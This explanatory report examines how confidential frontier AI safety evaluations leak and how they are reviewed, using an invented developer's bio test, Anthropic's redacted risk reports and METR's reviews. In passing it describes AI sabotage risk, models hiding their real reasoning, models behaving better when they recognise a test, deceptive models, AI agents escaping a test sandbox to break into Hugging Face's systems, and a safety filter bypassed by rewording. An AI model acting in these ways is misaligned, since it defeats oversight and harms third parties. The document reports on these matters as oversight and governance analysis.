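# Information leakage and security in the review of confidential frontier AI safety evaluations

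## What an evaluation report contains, who reviews it and how it can leak

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of them. Before releasing such a model, and sometimes afterwards, a developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could seriously help someone carry out acts such as making a biological weapon or attacking a computer network, or could carry them out itself. An evaluation report sets out the tests, their results and the developer's judgement of the risk. Developers publish versions of these reports under names such as "system card", "model card" and "risk report". They usually keep the fullest version confidential, because a detailed account of how a model could help someone make a weapon would be of some use to anyone trying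 to make one.

Most of the people who must act on such a report, including managers, hired testers and government officials, work outside the team that wrote it. Each step at which a new group receives the report and comments or decides on it is a review stage. Every stage provides another chance to catch mistakes, but it also adds people and computers through which the report can leak. A leak occurs when confidential material reaches someone not authorized to have it, whether by intent, by accident or because an intruder took it.

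### An invented report and its sensitive parts

Calder, a fictional developer, wants to know whether its new model, Heron, could guide someone with an undergraduate degree through laboratory work that normally takes years of practice. Its biology team writes 200 questions, each describing a failed experiment and asking for the cause. Working virologists answer 40 per cent correctly. Heron answers 31 per cent correctly with its normal safeguards, because it refuses many questions, and 57 per cent in a "helpful-only" version that Calder has not trained to refuse. The team also attacks the filter that will screen biological requests to the released model, and in 3 of 50 attempts a certain way of rewording a question gets past it. The team's report concludes that Heron could give a novice real help and that Calder should repair the filter before release. The report is sixty pages long, with transcripts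 of Heron's answers attached.

Calder has kept the 200 questions out of Heron's training data and off the internet. Developers train models on text from the web, so a leaked question may end up in the next model's training data. That model could then answer from memory, and nobody could tell whether a higher score reflected greater skill. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, sorts the contents of a biological evaluation into three tiers in its guide *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025): public, open to trusted networks of experts and officials, and private. It puts private test sets in the private tier, for developers, evaluators and national-security bodies that need them for a decision.

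The transcripts pose a more direct danger. When Heron answers a virology question correctly, it gives expert advice that may be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives as examples detailed information on acquiring chemical or biological weapons, on critical steps of an attack, and on particular pathogens where the facts are not widely known. The Forum adds "attention hazards", where a report alerts people to a kind of misuse they might not otherwise have considered, even if it doesn't explain how to do it.

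How sensitive a score is depends on the result. The Forum would publish scores in summary, along with the human comparison and an overall level of risk. If Heron had failed the test, Calder could publish nearly everything. But an attacker who sees that it scored 31 per cent with safeguards and 57 per cent without learns that the safeguards are worth defeating. Because sensitivity can vary in this way, the Forum marks several items, including the model's identity, as dependent on results.

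The rewording that got past the filter is the passage Calder has most reason to keep confidential. The Forum would keep specific vulnerabilities private until the developer fixes them, or for a set period such as 12 months. It would let trusted networks learn earlier that some model has a weakness, as long as neither the model nor the method is identifiable.

Opinions differ on how widely to share the details of elicitation, the use of prompts, software tools and extra training to bring out the most a model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities as possibly too sensitive to share. Many of the experts whom the Forum consulted wanted such methods in the public tier, and it is hard to interpret the 57 per cent without knowing how hard Calder's team pushed Heron. The Forum found too little agreement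 to make the details public and restricted them to trusted networks, but suggested that developers might publish the number of hours spent on elicitation.

Details of the model and its training are mainly trade secrets, but they can also be hazardous. A rival could copy Calder's method of selecting data, and the data that made Heron good at biology might do the same for a model with no safeguards. Staff names are sensitive too, because an attacker who knows which four people hold the transcripts could try to bribe them or lure them to a false login page. The Forum's guide favors publishing the background of study participants, but it has no entry for the staff who run the studies.

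### The review stages

Heron's report goes through six review stages. Their order can vary because outside evaluators may start their own tests while Calder's team is still writing.

| Review stage | What its readers must settle | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Whether the tests are sound and the results correct | Everything about their own tests, though little about Calder's other models |
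| Internal reviewers | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence | Methods, raw scores, a sample of questions and transcripts |
| Company decision-makers | Whether to release, delay or add safeguards | Scores, the conclusion, the state of the filter, any dissent among reviewers |
| Outside evaluators | Whether Calder's claims hold up under independent testing | The model, the methods and results, often transcripts and safeguard details |
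| Regulator or government tester | Whether the risk calls for action by the state | Results, methods, safeguards and incidents; for a tester, the model too |
| Readers of the public version | Whether to believe Calder's account | Methods in outline, main scores, an example question, the study's limits |

Managers can decide about Heron without reading the virology answers, but they need to know that a reviewer disagreed. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to describe notable disagreements and to state how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release.

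Outside evaluators want more than a summary for each of the three jobs that the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* gives them: confirming the developer's claims, testing by independent methods and adding expertise that the developer lacks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of detail that a developer might disclose about its own tests. At the lowest, the developer gives yes-or-no attestations, which are formal confirmations of a fact. METR, a non-profit evaluator, received one from OpenAI confirming that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The middle level adds methods, sample sizes and margins of error. At the highest, the evaluator receives the full internal reports with transcripts. Transcripts can reveal whether a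 low score means that the model lacks a skill or that the testers did a poor job of bringing it out. The pages with the most hazardous content are therefore also among the most useful to an independent checker, and organizing the report carefully does not remove that conflict.

Outside evaluators are also short of time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. McCaslin and colleagues link such haste to errors and misjudgements in testing. People in a hurry could plausibly also attach the wrong file to an email, though neither paper measures this.

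*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments see more than any other recipient. Only officials would see how Calder trained Heron, including a list of the biological data. Other developers and independent experts would receive test results and descriptions of safeguards. The paper concedes that the two categories overlap, since a technique for making a model behave may be both a safety measure and a commercial secret. It also requires that the officials be able to protect the material, understand it and have the authority to act on it independently. A biosecurity agency might be a better recipient of Heron's report than a general office that collects everything.

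Developers' voluntary promises to governments are looser than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, under which the company "aims" to share relevant information with authorities if a model reaches a critical capability and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This "may" include evaluation results, subject to confidentiality and proprietary considerations. The assessment found no commitment in the policy that the company will publish evaluation reports when it releases a model.

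Rival companies may see some of the material too. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to make it easier to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The vulnerabilities include "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Calder's discovery about its filter would fit that description.

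McCaslin and colleagues list 28 things that the public version of a good report should disclose, from the number of test questions to the human comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the list to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that each report included some useful details that the others lacked. This suggests that developers did not leave out every detail because it was dangerous, since another developer had sometimes judged the same kind of detail safe to publish.

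### Words for handling confidential material

Need to know is the rule that a person sees only what their task requires. Under it, Calder's chief executive gets the scores and the virologist who checks answers gets the transcripts. To apply the rule, Calder divides the material into compartments, each a part with its own list of permitted readers: the questions in one, the filter's weakness in another, the training details in a third. An audit log records who opened, copied or sent what, and when. A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement, is a contract in which a recipient promises not to pass the material on. It gives Calder grounds to sue after a breach, which is a deterrent, but it cannot bring the information back. (How well these measures work in practice is a separate matter.)

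Redaction means removing passages from a version of a document meant for a wider audience. McCaslin and colleagues give a redacted sample test question and answer. They blank out the pathogen and roughly a thousand words of procedure, but keep the outline of the task and a note that the question ranks at the 54th percentile for difficulty within the test. Readers can judge how demanding the test is without learning how to carry out the procedure.

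### Five routes out

Someone at Calder could publish the report by accident, by saving it in a folder that anyone with the link can open, or by drawing black boxes over the passage about the filter while leaving text underneath that a reader can copy. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, rates accidental exposure as the main danger for evaluation data and results. It places evaluation data among the kinds of access with the lowest overall risk, far below the power to alter a model's internals, but rates the risk of accidental exposure as "high".

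In a deliberate disclosure, a person with a right to read the report knowingly gives it to someone without that right, such as a competitor or a journalist. Suppose Calder's managers remove the 57 per cent figure from every version sent outside the company, and an employee gives the full report to a regulator. This may be a protected disclosure, which is a report of wrongdoing or danger that is legally protected from retaliation even when it reveals confidential material. Whether it qualifies depends on the applicable law, and Calder may call it a leak either way.

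Outside intruders can reach Calder's files without attacking Calder directly. Hurel and colleagues describe a theft that Google reported in August 2025. Thieves stole the access tokens of Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce, and used them to copy large volumes of those companies' data. An intruder could likewise use an outside evaluator's password to open Calder's files, even after the evaluator's contract ends if nobody closes the account.

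Someone with legitimate access to a report may share or reuse it beyond the agreed scope. For example, an evaluator might forward it to a colleague outside the project or keep a copy for another study. An evaluator who tests models for several companies also learns how each of them works, and Charnock and colleagues warn that this person could unintentionally carry that knowledge from one developer to a competitor. A confidentiality agreement can forbid the evaluator to send a file, but they will probably still remember what was in it.

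The remaining route is inference, in which a reader assembles a secret from pieces that look harmless individually. Suppose that Calder's public report names the field of biology it tested, an evaluator's blog post mentions that phrasing made a large difference, and a consultant's conference talk describes the sort of phrasing that confuses filters. Together, these come close to revealing the passage that Calder blacked out. Researchers have also used the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words to work out internal dimensions that its developer had not published. Inference can also reveal the source of an anonymous report. Kolt and colleagues would remove developers' names from some of the reports that circulate within the industry, but they note that a reader may recognise the developer from the tests it chose to run. An audit log may show nothing unusual in these cases,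 because nobody needs to open a file without permission.

### What a leak costs, and what secrecy costs

Calder can repair only some of the losses. It can fix the filter and replace the 200 questions, but this takes months of expert work, and the new scores will not be fully comparable with older ones. It cannot make the trade secrets, or any hazardous knowledge in the transcripts, secret again. The leak also damages trust. A developer that has had one report leak will show less to the next outside evaluator, even one who had no part in the leak. Hurel and colleagues describe developers already restricting access for fear of leaks, and evaluators lacking the information they need.

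The likelihood of these threats is still a matter of judgement. Charnock and colleagues think outside evaluators are unlikely to leak information. Hurel and colleagues, whose Google-supported study drew on 39 experts, call their ratings indicative. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that there is little public information about incidents.

There is better evidence for the opposite harm, in which secrecy hides a danger from the people who ought to judge it. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients kept taking it. These cases come from outside AI, but in both the seller controlled the evidence about its own product. Calder could mislead readers more mildly by publishing only the 31 per cent.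 The figure would be true, but readers would conclude that Heron does worse than the virologists, when it beats them without its safeguards.

Kolt and colleagues observe that requiring developers to hand over test results may deter some from testing rigorously, since a company cannot be made to disclose a danger it never looked for.

Another drawback of the Forum's tiers is that the public would see the most evidence about the models that worry their developers least. Some of the Forum's experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, so that others can check the claim. When a model does cross a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little beyond an overall risk level. To address this, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give the omitted details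 to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the public report. One more party would then hold the secret information, and the public would have to trust that body's judgement without seeing those details. Anthropic has tried something similar by letting outside reviewers see passages that it redacted from its risk reports.

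## Anthropic's risk reports and the reviewers who saw the redacted passages

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot risk report along with two reviews by people who had read the passages redacted from the public version. Anthropic's safety policy would require such reports for more capable models, and the company wanted to test the process before any decision depended on it. The report covered sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions, rather than its misuse by people, contribute to a later catastrophe. Most of the evidence came from Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when drafting began.

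### The pilot report of October 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) names its four authors and two internal reviewers from Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. Many more people could read the redacted passages, because Anthropic (2025) made them all available to the stress-testing team, METR and its technical employees more broadly. Anthropic said it withheld text from everyone else because some of it would directly increase the risk of misuse, and some would reveal commercially sensitive details without enough public benefit to justify it.

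METR worked on its review from 20 August until late October, whereas some outside testers had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first sent a small METR team a draft showing the proposed redactions and their replacement wording. The team could discuss the material with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel, but could not discuss it with the rest of METR's core staff until later. METR also received a draft of the internal review, unredacted samples from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher danger level for Opus 4. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model. Without such permission, confidentiality agreements can stop two evaluators of the same model from comparing their findings.

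METR wrote a checklist of the assumptions its judgement would rest on, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one with a short explanation. The assumptions included that no training had aimed to silently reduce a dangerous capability, and that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential and that METR had not seen. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers. To test the answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen what Anthropic had written. Anthropic appealed for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication METR had managed only one interview, which turned up no substantial inconsistencies but is thin support for so many technical answers.

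METR accomplished more with its written questions. Anthropic had answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or replies. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out its real reasons. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible after all, and revised parts of the report. METR also saw Anthropic's estimates of how much "effective compute", a measure of computing power that allows for better methods, had increased between models, but it could not verify them directly.

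METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance relating to sabotage risk. An outsider can't confirm this answer, but a false one would have been risky because many employees could read the report and METR could contact some of them privately.

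### Four criteria for judging a redaction

Anthropic asked METR to comment on its redactions under four headings:

- **Scope:** the general nature and extent of the redactions.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave publicly, and if not, why.
- **Balancing test:** whether the redactions weighed the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency.
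- **Materiality:** whether any of the hidden text bore on METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

METR found the pilot's redactions relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the state of some internal research. METR agreed that the material was either hazardous or commercially sensitive, and thought that publishing it would have done little for transparency or safety, or even caused some harm. Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this publicly to give readers some assurance that nothing was missing elsewhere.

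Taken literally, the materiality criterion covers hidden text that matters to a disagreement, but not hidden text that may lead a reviewer to agree with a report. In the pilot, METR relied on redacted information about effective compute, and about the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, when it accepted that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor and that the report's conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1. METR reported this anyway, calling these the only redactions material to its assessment, and recommended that Anthropic summarize them. The final public version describes some of the difference between the two models and mentions that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in compute.

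A member of the public can therefore learn that a figure exists, roughly what it measures, and that one outside group has seen it and relied on it, but not what the figure is or whether it is correct.

### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic sent METR its next sabotage risk report, on Claude Opus 4.6, on 11 February 2026. Anthropic says near the beginning of the public version that it has removed some text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts five redactions, each with a footnote. Anthropic attributed four to "intellectual property protection" and one to "public safety reasons".

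METR applied the same four criteria and mostly accepted these labels. One of the four intellectual-property redactions contained no intellectual property, though METR agreed it was commercially sensitive. METR would have labelled the fifth "public safety and operational security", which suggests part of the passage would have helped someone attack Anthropic. In all five cases, METR thought disclosure would do Anthropic some harm without much improving public understanding of the risk, although the company could have released some information from one passage with little harm. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

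Much of what METR learned never appeared in Anthropic's report, even behind a redaction. METR asked Anthropic to clarify more than two dozen points and received answers in private correspondence. It did not judge whether each answer belonged in the report, but its review shows where the answers changed its mind. They led METR to withdraw three objections and downgrade another from significant to minor. The downgraded objection concerned an automated scan of Anthropic's training environments for incentives to seek power. METR's review disclosed, as Anthropic's report had not, that the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of the environments, though Anthropic staff had done a basic check of those by hand.

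METR also disclosed that Anthropic had privately admitted to methodological problems in a test of covert sabotage, and that the model had probably done worse on it than the report claimed. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at sabotage and slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Reviewers who can publish such details give the public more information than a judgment of the redactions alone.

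Anthropic revised the report after reading METR's draft review. METR then published two reviews, one of the 11 February version and one of the 3 March version. The second omits two significant and six minor issues that appeared in the first. The findings on the redactions are the same in both reviews, which describe five passages and raise the same points about their labels. METR (2026) recommends the February review to readers because it covers the report as METR originally received it. Readers can compare the two reviews to see what Anthropic changed under review. For the pilot, METR had published only its final assessment, noting in a footnote that an earlier draft contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, compared with 9 and 3 in the published version.

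Anthropic also had to check METR's text before publication because the two organizations have a mutual non-disclosure agreement. In 2025, Anthropic asked for no changes. In 2026, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how scale and training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and told readers it had done so. Anthropic could also veto the whole review. METR accepted this for the pilot phase but wants to limit future publication checks to redactions. The one safeguard during the pilot was that Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout, that it was reviewing the report, so if Anthropic had used its veto, outsiders could at least have noticed that the review never appeared.

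### Evidence withheld without a redaction

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, the first under its rewritten safety policy, covered several kinds of risk. METR reviewed the section on whether models could automate research and development. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in that section. But the section relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic kept private, including internal test suites, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of 16 employees. METR saw some of this material but did not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate.

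Readers can see where a report has a marked redaction, but they can't tell what a one-sentence summary of private evidence leaves out. Anthropic's summary of the survey contained an error. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Five had initially answered otherwise, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. METR learned through correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) listed this as a significant issue in its original review because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

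METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence and prepared a second review on that assumption. It had also obtained the survey questions, which Anthropic had not published, and could tell readers that the lowest probability option was "<50% chance", so an employee who put the risk at 2 per cent would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45 per cent. However, METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees. It judged the evidence in the report inadequate to support the report's conclusion. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the months of public use of the model.

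METR finished its reviews of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 after Anthropic had released the models, so the reviews could not affect the original release decisions. They could still correct the record, improve later reports and inform the public.

### Who reads the full report inside a developer

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July sets out how the company prepares and approves a risk report. Specialists assess the risks and write a draft, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether to approve the report. They send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints board members. The board and the Trust must also give their approval if the case for going ahead depends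 largely on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

Anthropic promises to share the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. These readers can object if the public version is misleading, and the policy provides an anonymous way to report noncompliance, with a choice of recipients. But an intruder could take over any of their accounts to get the report. A strict need-to-know rule would reduce that risk by excluding most of these readers, which would also leave fewer people able to object.

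The policy allows redactions for legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic commits to acknowledge every redaction in the public version and aims to give a brief reason for each. In a formal external review, Anthropic would withhold from the reviewer only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights, such as the right to treat information as confidential. The policy explicitly rules out redacting a passage from the reviewer's copy just because it is sensitive or might leak.

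Other developers have described narrower arrangements. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff examines the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, with oversight by a board committee. Employees outside the group may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council approve the company's response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability.

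### The August 2026 report

Anthropic commits to an external review only when a risk report meets two conditions. The report must cover a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research, and it must be "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted. The Trust may also request a review of any report.

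The Trust had not done so when Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) and the commentator thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). thezvi wanted at least that much for the next report. Outside reviews appeared in time, including one by the biosecurity organization SecureBio. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi later reported that METR had questioned a Risk Report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. He most likely meant this report.

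The report included a review by Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's own models. According to The Next Web, staff gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The task took 24 minutes. The review began by acknowledging the conflict of interest in having a Claude model review an assessment of Claude models. It called the section under review candid and largely faithful, but criticized Anthropic for redacting one incident in full. In the model's assessment, the incident was among the most informative about alignment, and Anthropic could have published an abstracted account of it. Anthropic printed the criticism and called it fair.

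The public would therefore not know that an important incident is missing from the report if Anthropic had not chosen to publish an unfavourable comment. Mythos 5 could search far more internal material than METR received for the pilot, which helps it find omissions. But it cannot replace an independent reviewer, because Anthropic built the model, chose what it could see and decided whether to publish the result. Each such review also gives another system broad access to confidential material.

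### Redactions in METR's review of GPT-5

In Anthropic's pilot, the company redacted its own document, and METR could compare the versions before and after. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the redacted document was METR's own report, which OpenAI reviewed before publication and from which some text was removed.

Lucas Sato, a METR employee, later listed the missing material in a comment on the discussion site LessWrong. METR had removed further details and specific wording from its assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report it had given OpenAI on 1 August. He said the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review a public document that METR did not intend as robust formal oversight.

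Readers can see from his list which kinds of material are missing, but they have to trust METR that the cuts were harmless. METR both removed the text and judged whether the removal was fair, whereas with Anthropic's reports those roles belonged to two separate organizations.

METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The redaction summary at the top of the report states that no company's redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, except where the report explicitly notes otherwise. This is more useful than a forum comment because every reader sees it and it applies to all four companies in the same terms.

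### Who chooses the reviewer and the evidence

Anthropic selects its own external reviewers. Its policy requires that they have relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone there, and it excludes teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The company must also consult its board and obtain the Trust's approval. These rules would keep out an obviously compromised reviewer, but they don't let an evaluator whom Anthropic dislikes insist on a review. METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, though developers give it free access to their models. An evaluator that needs this access has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies that provide it.

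Anthropic also decides what evidence a reviewer sees. METR's checklist asks the company to confirm that it has held back nothing essential, but an evaluator without access to internal systems has few ways to test the answer. One way is to interview staff, but the pilot produced only one interview. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic went further in October 2026, giving six METR employees access to its systems comparable to that of its own risk assessors and the right to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

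A separate METR project, published in November 2026, shows that redactions can limit what the public learns even when a reviewer has seen a great deal. Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave METR internal data, which METR analysed alongside employee interviews to find out whether the company's progress was accelerating. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR called its access to the data unprecedented, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions restricted how METR could present its more detailed estimates, so the public received the rough figure while more precise ones stayed with METR and Anthropic. In its earlier review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR had been able to assure readers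 that the redacted passages had no large influence on its conclusions.

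## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage reports mostly using documents that Anthropic had selected and answers that Anthropic had written. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Embedded evaluators can find problems that nobody outside would know to ask about, but they also see a good deal of information that a competitor would want.

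### Why evaluators asked for internal access

Outside testing has usually begun late. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. Most of the training is already over at that stage. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that people in the field consider testing at this stage insufficient, because a model may have behaved deceptively during training and because the developer's own use of a model can be risky even if it is never released.

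Tests of a finished model are also becoming harder to interpret. Some models can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better during the test. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless until release, so outside evaluators need deeper access. Training records could help. According to TecnoAndroid, John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety group, has said that only such records show whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of whether it resists shutdown. If the developer did, a good score would be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

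Evaluators had also learned that a short visit limits how much they can examine. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, sent three people to investigate. Reuters reports that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

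### Why the companies feared leaks to rivals

In theory, an embedded evaluator lets a developer disclose less to the public. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* describes an independent party who reviews sensitive internals and reports only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claims more credible. For example, the public could learn, without seeing the training data, that training had not rewarded deception. But the evaluator would have seen the data and might work with a competitor next. METR's last Frontier Risk Report drew on non-public information from four competitors: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

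People familiar with the talks between evaluators and the companies told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. The companies were also seeking valuations of a trillion dollars or more in share offerings, so they could lose a lot of money if a rival learned a training method.

Redaction does not neatly solve this problem, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Anthropic redacted one such fact, the effective-compute estimate, from its pilot report.

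### The October negotiations

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside reviewers to be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. Two anonymous sources with knowledge of the private talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic disputed part of these accounts.

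One measure under discussion was to have company employees observe the embedded teams at work. An observer might notice someone copying a file they had no reason to copy. But the observer would also learn which files interested the evaluators, and other employees might speak less freely with a colleague listening.

The companies also discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would keep a person from moving between rivals during a project, though not afterwards. It would also make evaluators, who are already scarce, unavailable to other developers. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organization was struggling to hire enough researchers. A strict version of the rule would weaken one of the main arguments for outside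 evaluators, that they can pool rare expertise and apply it at several developers. METR later reached agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the rule, if adopted, cannot have applied to whole organizations.

Anthropic told Reuters that "seeking significant control" did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those evaluators learned how its models operate and the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

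Approving a report and redacting it can differ little in practice. A contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A developer that defines "confidential" broadly enough can remove most of what makes a finding persuasive while still letting the evaluator state it.

A developer can also influence a report without removing anything, because the evaluator wants to be invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". When METR and Redwood published their Hugging Face investigation, they said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They also said they had edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and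 tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

No law or agreed standard settled these questions. In September, leading AI executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Independent evaluation was one of its four safety measures, but the accord contained no rules for carrying it out. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a public letter asking for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

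METR made its own proposal on 14 October, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access, Reuters reported the next day. Private interviews would be hard to reconcile with a company observer in the room. METR also wrote that month that evaluators studying unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions has. Mother Jones notes that this includes training code and the company's simulation tools.

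### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. It was developing three tiers of access, which Reuters describes as follows:

- **First tier:** evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Second tier:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, and they can challenge the redactions publicly.
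- **Third tier:** evaluators have access similar to an employee's, with publication rights much like those of the second tier.

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier. Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. METR could therefore learn things in conversation that it had not known to request.

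Supplying the laptops improves security because confidential files can stay on machines that Anthropic manages. But a company that can monitor its laptops might also be able to see which employees contacted the evaluators. An employee with something awkward to report might prefer not to use a company laptop to do it.

In the earlier sabotage reviews, Anthropic could have blocked the whole text. It now cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can still require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction and explain why, as long as it doesn't reveal the hidden information.

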